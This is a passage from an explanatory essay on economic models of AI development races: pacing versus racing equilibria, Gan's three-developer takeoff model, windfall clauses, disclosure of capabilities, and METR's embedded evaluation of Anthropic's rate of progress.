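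The worked case so far has used only the difference between *α* and *β*, but this cutoff depends on *α* itself. With *α* = 0.20 and *β* = 0.10, the cutoff is 0.10, so a hazard of 0.08 lies in the middle region, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. With *α* = 0.14 and *β* = 0.04, the cutoff is 0.07, so at the same hazard only pacing is an equilibrium. The payoffs of 10 and 7.7 are the same in both cases, but a rival's progress hurts more in the first. The middle region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so fiercer competition widens the range of hazards at which two firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave.

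The middle region resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate it with a firm that stands at the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and considers slowing down. If the rival follows the pacing profile, it catches up and both firms develop safely permanently. If the rival always races, slowing down until it catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing straight away. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximizing firm that expects its rival to race will still choose to race.

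When a company says it can't slow down alone, we therefore can't tell which game it is in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading figures in American AI thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down by itself. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in the middle region, where a firm would gladly slow down if it expected its rival to do so.

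### Rivals that never slow down

The name "pacing only" makes the top region sound safer than it is. Suppose two firms are level at the threshold and one races whatever the other does. The other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing firm is then more capable and determines the hazard. Tan assumes this situation, and his conclusion holds there however high the hazard is.

The racing profile fails in the top region because it requires a firm to race even when it is ahead and at the threshold, where slowing down would earn it more. A rival that cares about its profits would therefore not race in every situation. But some rivals might, if their managers think the danger is imaginary, for example, or a government has ordered them to win.

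*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this possibility in a related model. A firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger disappears once all firms have stopped. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, so Fudenberg and Koh describe the problem as "coordination, not competition". They then assume each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If firms have little confidence in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of confidence, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria. If confidence is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Trust, the first factor on Askell and colleagues' list, therefore matters even when the danger is large enough that both firms want to stop.

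Even in the middle and top regions, firms can lose the opportunity to pace by starting too late. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.08, firms that are level but already above the threshold can either race on or pause until safety catches up, with flat profits and continuing danger in the meantime. Pausing is better for both only if they are less than about 1.14 units above the threshold. Joint racing widens the gap by half a unit a year, so after roughly 2.3 years beyond the threshold, the firms would prefer to keep racing even if each were sure the other would stop. With a hazard of 0.12, they would reach that point after nearly four years.

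### How the threat of a race supports restraint

The pacing profile relies on a mild punishment. If one firm gets ahead, its rival races to catch up, and then both can return to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a harsher rule, the grim trigger from Skyrms's repeated game, under which any departure from pacing starts a permanent race.

A threat to race works only if the firm making it would want to carry it out. It would if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. The equilibrium in which both firms race therefore helps sustain the one in which both pace. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one. If the hazard stays within this limit and the firms start level at the threshold, permanent pacing is an equilibrium if and only if joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing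 at every level of capability they will reach.

This condition is demanding because it must hold at every level of capability. Suppose both firms expect the profits from racing to jump at some future level, perhaps because AI can then do most of the research. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing at that level, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, even if pacing is better at every level before it.

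Under a grim trigger, if one firm mistakes a rival's routine upgrade for a breach, the race that follows never ends. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness is useful because it prevents a misreading from starting a spiral of distrust. With exponential profits, the firms don't need the grim trigger, because the pacing profile works from the same lower cutoff and lets them recover.

The arrangement that suits the firms best is not always the safest. In part of the middle region, when *α* is greater than *r* + *λ*, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that leaves both firms better off than pacing does. The firms take turns developing above the threshold, and each accepts some risk of disaster during the other's turn in return for its own turn. Both could keep to this agreement and still endanger everyone else. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.08, this equilibrium requires *α*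 to be above 0.23.

### Faster safety progress and more patient firms

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked case, joint pacing is worth 14.3 instead of 10, because firms can grow faster without risk. The lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02. With *α* = 0.20, the upper cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04, so at a hazard of 0.08 the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

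Faster safety progress also makes a race less dangerous by narrowing the gap between capability and safety, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the reduction in racing's growth advantage. Their proof assumes that each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the step before. If the hazard instead grew faster and faster as capability pulled away from safety, a narrower gap would matter more and the proof would not apply. Racing can also remain an equilibrium in their model even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily but slowly enough with the gap.

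The discount rate doesn't affect either cutoff when the hazard is constant, but it matters when the hazard grows, because the most dangerous years of a race come late and an impatient firm gives them little weight. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with *α* − *β* and *g* as before. At a discount rate of 0.15, joint pacing beats joint racing if each unit of distance adds more than about 0.013 to the yearly hazard. At a rate of 0.30, each unit must add more than about 0.029. A company that has to impress investors within months is likely to behave like a firm with the higher rate.

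### More firms, uncertain safety and smaller disasters

More than two companies train frontier models, but that alone doesn't make restraint impossible. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping extends to any number of firms if each firm immediately sees when another stops. Extra rivals can even make a joint race less attractive. If each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit growth by *β*, profits grow at only *α* − 2*β* when three firms race. With *α* = 0.14 and *β* = 0.04, joint pacing then pays more than joint racing above a hazard of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for two firms. But every rival has to notice a breach and respond to it, and one firm that always races can spoil the arrangement for everyone.

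In other models, having more competitors encourages racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs and lets research build up safety knowledge instead of assuming a threshold that rises at a constant rate. Gan also finds that more labs make each one race harder.

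Much of the disagreement comes from whether rivals can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust continuously, whereas those in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model decide only once, so none can respond to a breach by speeding up. Even in that model, a firm that commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, provided they believe the commitment. Unilateral restraint therefore looks more promising than in the table at the start, where a careful developer loses to one that rushes.

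The model assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate, so it could understate or overstate the value of restraint. If pacing freed researchers and computers for safety work, *g* would rise and restraint would be worth more than the model implies. If safety researchers needed to study more capable models, slowing capability would also slow safety progress, and restraint would be worth less.

The firms also need to agree on where the threshold is. In the model, both can see it, so both know when one has crossed it. Real developers have only tests and judgment, and a company that sincerely believes its new system is safe may look to a rival as if it has broken the agreement. This would be a weakness even between two firms that both wanted to pace. Askell and colleagues worried about this too, because companies can't respond reliably to a breach without a clear line between keeping an agreement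 and breaking it.

Restraint in the model depends most heavily on the assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits. If each disaster instead permanently halved profits and the firms carried on, a hazard of 0.08 would reduce expected profits only as much as a hazard of 0.04 did before. Joint racing would then be worth 1/(0.05 + 0.04), or about 11.1, compared with 10 for pacing, so the firms would race at a hazard where they could have paced under the original assumption. A company that expects to survive the most likely accidents, such as a damaging cyberattack carried out with its model, has much less reason to hold back than one that fears the end of the industry.

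## How much of the pressure comes from the prize for being first

Arguments that racing is inevitable and arguments that restraint can be stable differ first on how much a developer gains by beating its rivals. In Tan's model the follower gets almost nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm that falls behind earns less but can catch up. Developers also have other reasons to hurry, since they prefer earlier profits and may care little about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A model that Gan published in November 2026 separates these motives and estimates how much each adds to the danger.

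### Three developers in a takeoff period

Gan models three developers through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own computing power (compute), which doubles every six months, and divides it among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the baseline, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The safety share is fixed, and each developer chooses one capability research share for the whole period, with the rest going to customers.

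The danger at any moment is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* depend on capability. A year of safety research at the baseline share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slower therefore means reaching each level with more knowledge, but also spending more time exposed at each level. If safety research taught nothing, delay would only add danger.

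A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys all of them. If they survive, each has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. A developer's payoff is

(chance of survival) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p* × 3*B*)

where *T* is its arrival date in months, *r* is its monthly discount rate of 0.25% and *p* is its chance of winning the prize. Arriving early helps without settling the matter. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

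### The value of a month

Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to *H* = 1.39. Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which *H* falls when slower research makes the takeoff one month longer. A month is worth about 0.083 at the speed of the race. If all three developers took an extra month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

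For the three companies together, that month costs only 0.25% in delayed profits, because one of them still wins the prize. The month is worth more than that to them, so they would keep adding months until the value of another month had fallen to 0.25%.

A developer that delays on its own lowers the industry's total hazard by about 2.8%, because its systems produce only a third of it. The developer loses 0.25% by waiting, and its chance of the prize drops from 33.3% to 31.7%. Its stake is worth 2*B* on average (*B*, plus a one-in-three chance of 3*B*), so the lower chance reduces the stake by 0.05*B*, or 2.5%. The two losses also add up to about 2.8%, so the developer has no reason to slow down.

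Multiplying by three puts this on the same scale as the industry's calculation. A racing developer accepts another month only if the value of a month is at least 8.3%, a hurdle 33 times as high as the industry's. With *N* developers, the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *κ* is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075 per month) and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 and the contest contributes 7.5. The other 0.5 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality: a catastrophe would destroy three companies, but each developer counts only its own loss.

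### How much of the danger the prize explains

The table compares the race with a common rule, which here means the single research share that maximizes the developers' joint payoff. Each middle row removes one of the two forces that make the race differ from the common rule.

| | Compute for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
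| Each counts all the losses its own research causes, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each counts only its own losses, but speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. The takeoff still ends because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months, 0.06% of the available compute is more than three times as much as half of the compute available at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

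Removing the contest from the race lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the developers first start counting all the losses their own research causes, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan's estimate that the contest explains 65% of the gap is the average of 91% and 39%.

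The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. The contest gives a developer a 2.5% reason to hurry each month. If the developer also ignores two thirds of the losses it may cause, the danger must be three times as large to hold it back, or 7.5% rather than 2.5%. Removing either force therefore weakens the other, so whichever is removed first is credited with their joint effect.

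Lowering the full-speed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 25% shrinks the gap from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if it is removed before the other cause, developers ignoring one another's losses, and 20% if it is removed after. The average is 44%, so the other cause explains the larger part.

### Where the calibration breaks down

These inputs describe a scenario and don't measure the real industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest to the level that would make them do so. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, so the contest had to account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the prize would have to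 be to explain such a fast race despite such a large danger. How much a real company gains by arriving a month early remains unknown.

A developer might also go fast because it thinks the danger is small, in which case the prize accounts for less of the gap. When the prize is removed first, its share of the gap is 69% at a full-speed probability of 25%, 35% at 15%, and zero at about 11.8%. Below that, developers would put more than half their compute into research even if speed won them nothing. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the matching figure in the model should be higher, but some developers may well be near or below 11.8%, and shrinking the prize would do little to slow them.

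The fit also fails when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so hurrying through avoids more exposure and a month of delay is worth less. The 13-month limit falls within the range of the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts, which run from 9 to 18 months. Developers still race, though. If the contest keeps its baseline strength, developers facing a 9-month takeoff put the maximum of 95% into research. The fit can also fail if catastrophe would remain more than about 49% likely after a year's pause for safety research, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having models in use rather than from training new ones.

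The size of the prize also matters less than it seems, because the push towards speed depends on *κ* multiplied by *π*. A prize worth only 5% of the industry's value would create as much pressure as one worth half if each month of head start slightly more than doubled a developer's odds. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different game, in which players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it against each other. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but also more likely to cause a disaster. Players can end up reckless even if they all fear being wiped out far more than they value winning, provided the technology gives the most reckless player a large enough advantage.

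Gan's model is also limited because its developers choose their research share once and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that see when a rival stops and can stop in response. They prove that competing firms advance at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm that always assumes its rival is about to stop. These two limits are the same if a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits. In that case, competing firms go no further than a monopolist would, although two firms that maximized their joint profits would stop sooner. The prize creates much more pressure when a developer can take a lead before anyone responds.

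### The number of developers

Adding developers strengthens both forces in Gan's model, because each developer counts a smaller part of the industry's losses and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle for one more month of delay is 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four put in the maximum of 95% and face an 81% probability.

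This comparison assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard, the pull of the prize on each developer is strongest when there are three, and research shares can fall as more join. Total risk still rose with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which went up to five developers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who also find a crowded race more dangerous, show that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make a catastrophe less likely, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Above a critical number of firms, it makes a catastrophe more likely. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in a concentrated industry, even while delaying AGI. In an account of the paper by the University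 of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, the three developers would stop racing if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would then work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would win the prize a third of the time whatever it did.

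Publication also removes the hazard externality. A developer working alone gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival. On a shared frontier, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, and raises the shared hazard by a third as much. The developer therefore weighs benefit against danger in the same proportion as the industry would, and research falls to the common rule's 0.06%, compared with 0.33% when only the contest is removed.

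The result holds only if developers publish everything immediately. Gan notes that a delay in publishing gives the publisher a head start, that keeping research private restores the reason to hurry, and that foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also leaves out two dangers that publication could increase. It holds the number of developers fixed, although published methods would make it easier for new ones to enter, and it counts only loss of control as catastrophe, so it leaves out criminals' use of the published research.

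### One developer slows down

If one developer alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of the drop comes from the careful developer no longer adding its third of the hazard. If its rivals had not responded, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%. The careful developer arrives roughly four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

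Milder restraint by one developer does no better relative to a common rule. A developer that cuts its research share to 10% achieves 30% of what a common rule at that level would. Even these gains depend on each company's systems adding their own hazard, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the most advanced system adds to the hazard.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up. When one developer drops back, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with three developers, the other two are also in a closer contest with each other, which makes a head start more valuable. After one developer takes a small step back, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N*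 − 2) times *B*. With three developers the threshold is 3*B*, which equals the baseline prize, so the others don't respond to a small step back. With four developers the threshold is 8*B*.

A voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule would not hold either, because at that slow pace a month of delay is worth far less than a single developer would need to accept it. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race. The accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, lets each company choose its own speed.

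### Sharing the prize through a windfall clause

Making winning worth less also weakens the race. If the winner in Gan's model had to give away two thirds of the prize, and the developers put no value on the gift, *π* would fall from a half to a quarter and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Sharing also works in Tan's model. In the earlier example, where the system is worth 20, a player would rather follow than lead if the follower received 30% of the value instead of nothing.

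In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract that could reduce the prize for being first. Companies would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, defined as profits they couldn't earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The aim was to spread the benefits of AI widely. Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether such a contract would also make a race safer in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

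They add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in the version where every team knows every team's capability. The winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. A team values seeing the whole prize go to good causes at 1 − *d*, on the same scale that puts a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Since part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins, the teams have less to fight over, and they behave as if their enmity had fallen from *e* to

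*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*)

Suppose two teams compete with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 2, and value money they donate at 70% of money they keep (*d* = 0.3). Without a clause, the probability of disaster is 23% and each team's expected payoff is 0.58. If the winner gives away half the prize, the probability of disaster falls to 14% and the payoff rises to 0.62. If the winner gives away the whole prize, neither team has a reason to cut corners, so the probability of disaster falls to zero and the payoff rises to 0.70.

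The teams gain from the full clause as long as they value the donation at more than 58% of keeping the prize. That is a high threshold for a profit-seeking company, but it falls as the race becomes more dangerous, because a team's expected payoff without the clause falls too. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the probability of disaster without the clause is 83% and a team's expected payoff is 0.03, so even a company that values charity very little would do better by signing.

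A company might still prefer to let its rivals sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues therefore have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so a company loses nothing by signing first. They also consider companies that sign after learning who is ahead. If the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4 without a clause, again with *d* = 0.3, giving away 68% of the prize is enough to make complete safety its best choice, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A leader so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway gains nothing from the clause and would refuse. The clause is therefore hardest to agree on when one company has a commanding lead, though in this model that is also when the race is least dangerous.

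### Whether companies would honour the clause

The clause benefits the winner by making its rivals take more care during the race. Once the winner has won, it has already had that benefit, so its reason for signing is gone. Bova and colleagues show that companies rarely want to withdraw during the race, but acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. If the clause's drafters had $10 million to make the contract watertight, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike doubts that courts have ever handled a dispute much more lopsided than a thousand to one. He says the figures are invented, and a reader replied that extra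 spending on lawyers brings diminishing returns, but even a small chance of escape would be worth trillions to the company.

A developer might not need a loophole to avoid paying. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis by a law student, argues that under English law a developer would usually do better to break the contract and risk being sued. If the case came to court before the profits arrived, the court might dismiss the damages as remote speculation. The developer could also sell its technology to a buyer that hadn't signed the clause, and a court wouldn't undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. The analysis recommends basing the clause on a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to keep a promise to pay money.

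Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit managers and give them a reason to move faster. The model is weak here because it assumes that companies value the donations equally whoever wins. If the winner's executives choose where the money goes, control of a vast charitable fund becomes a prize for being first. Having an independent body choose the recipients under rules agreed in advance would avoid this.

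The nearest real pledge so far is much smaller. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund ahead of its stock market listing (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The pledge needs stockholders' approval, the fund sits within the company, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which has also promised to share its gains, has decided who will choose the beneficiaries (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*). Shares set aside in advance are harder to take back than a promise about future profits. But Anthropic would give up the same percentage whether it finished first or last, so the pledge barely changes what it gains by winning.

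## What rivals can see of each other's progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, which suggests that developers should reveal as much as possible about their progress. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take greater risks when they know how capable everyone is. What outside evaluators should make public depends on how this apparent conflict is resolved.

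### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues solve their race model under three assumptions about what the teams know. Most of the earlier results came from the version in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the private version each team knows only its own capability, and in the public version every team knows everyone's. The table compares the versions for two teams with enmity *e* = 1 and capabilities between 0 and *μ* = 2.

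| Whose capability the teams know | Safety level they choose | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 (complete safety) | 0% |
| Only their own | Half the team's own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

As shown earlier, a team that knows neither team's capability has no reason to cut its precautions when *μ* is this large. But a team that knows its own capability can tell when it is weak. A team with a capability of 0.4 has only a 20% chance of being the stronger team, so it has little to lose by cutting precautions and chooses a safety level of 0.2. A team with a capability of 1.6 expects to win 80% of the time and chooses 0.8. The stronger team still wins, but when both are weak, the winner has taken few precautions.

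When developers can see each other's progress, the risk of disaster depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chooses a safety level of 0.3, its rival can overtake only by taking no precautions, which guarantees a disaster. If the leader chose a higher level, the rival could overtake while keeping some precautions, and at *e* = 1 it would prefer this to losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. In a quarter of races, the leader is at least 1 ahead and can choose complete safety without being overtaken. In 44% of races, its lead is below 0.5 and disaster is more likely than not.

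Knowing nothing is always the safest of the three conditions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 42% when teams know everyone's capability and 56% when they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when enmity is low and capability matters little, and guard their knowledge otherwise. They also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement would need.

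Their model assumes that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that assumption. They model two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*mk*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race and e is the mathematical constant. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

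Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are made public, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually less risky than private knowledge. They also find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. So are races in which the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner, because safety is then more of a public good, and each side is tempted to leave it to the other.

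It's unclear where AI falls on this scale. Most frontier models are iterations of earlier ones, which suggests a high *m*, but a single release seldom decides which developer wins commercially.

Teams in both models also estimate their rivals' capabilities correctly on average, but real competitors can be badly wrong. Not knowing that a rival is weak can speed up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project, and that Einstein later wrote he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

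### How a delay in detection rewards a breach

Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* through a deployment lag. An advance earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it, *L* years after making it. The firms start level and hold back together. If one secretly begins to race, the other finds out *L* years later and then races too.

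By that time, the firm that broke the understanding is (1 − *g*)*L* units ahead, where *g* is the speed at which safety advances. Its rival can't close the gap, because both are now at full speed. In the earlier example, with *g* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.10, a two-year lag gives the firm a one-unit lead, which makes its profits about 10.5% higher than in an even race for as long as no disaster occurs.

The racer benefits from a longer lag because it spends more time competing against a rival that is still holding back and enters the open race with a larger lead. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the worked case with *α* = 0.20. Continued pacing is worth 10 in every row, and all values count from the moment a firm's choices first affect its profits.

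| Hazard per year | Value of a breach noticed at once | Value of a breach noticed after two years | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 5 months |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 2.1 years |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.2 years |

If the hazard is below 0.05, pacing fails even with a very short lag, because both firms do better by racing. If it is 0.10 or more, pacing can last however long the lag is, because the danger alone keeps a firm from racing while its rival paces. Transparency matters between these values, especially near 0.05, where pacing is only slightly better than racing.

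These lags are long partly because profits in the example grow by only 10% a year when both firms race. If growth, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, each lag in the last column would be a tenth as long, and 2.1 years would become two and a half months. The mathematical model also understates the value of secrecy for AI developers, because it assumes that a hidden AI model does nothing until its owner deploys it. A real developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which could make its hidden lead grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L*. The danger may also begin before the model is deployed.

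Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough on average, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. If it is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so they go somewhat further than they would if each saw the other's choice immediately.

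Fudenberg and Koh then make firms unsure whether their rival is a type that never stops. When firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because firms lose less by waiting for proof. Once detection is fast enough, that equilibrium returns.

### Position and conduct

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race only once, so knowing who is ahead can only affect how much safety they give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know from the start that they are level, but a firm sees a change in its rival's speed only after a lag and can then respond. Seeing a rival's conduct can therefore help sustain restraint in a continuing race, even though knowing its position can make a one-off race more reckless.

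A disclosure that shows whether a developer is keeping to an agreement often also shows where it stands against its rivals. A test score for an unreleased model, for example, may show that a developer has kept to an agreed pace, but also that it is only slightly ahead of a rival. An evaluator could keep the developer's relative position private by examining everything and publishing only whether the developer had stayed within the limit. Rivals would then learn what they need to sustain an agreement and relatively little about who was ahead.

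That requires a limit precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing has gone further than the science supports. She writes that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A limit on using AI in AI research would also be hard to check. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* points out that auditors might have to classify which of a company's interactions with its models were automating that research.

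### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called these "embedded evaluators" the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to pace. They would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

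Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for other companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains a looser promise. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which could mean much less access. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of American AI legislation.

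The first team came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's six evaluators workspace and company equipment, but kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

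On 5 November, METR published its findings on how fast Anthropic was progressing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October the evaluators had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. They also learned when models had become available to most employees, a date that rivals can't infer from product launches. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

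Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. An outsider could conclude from this that Anthropic had probably sped up, but could not use the estimate to enforce a precise limit. If developers had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times the old rate, an outsider could not tell from the estimate whether Anthropic had complied.

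The result also depends on the measure. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on a combined index of many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies'.

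According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate concern in a race, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. A rival deciding whether to slow down would also have to rely on METR's judgment.

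The evaluators found things outsiders would have missed. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks after 15 July, so outsiders still faced a long delay.

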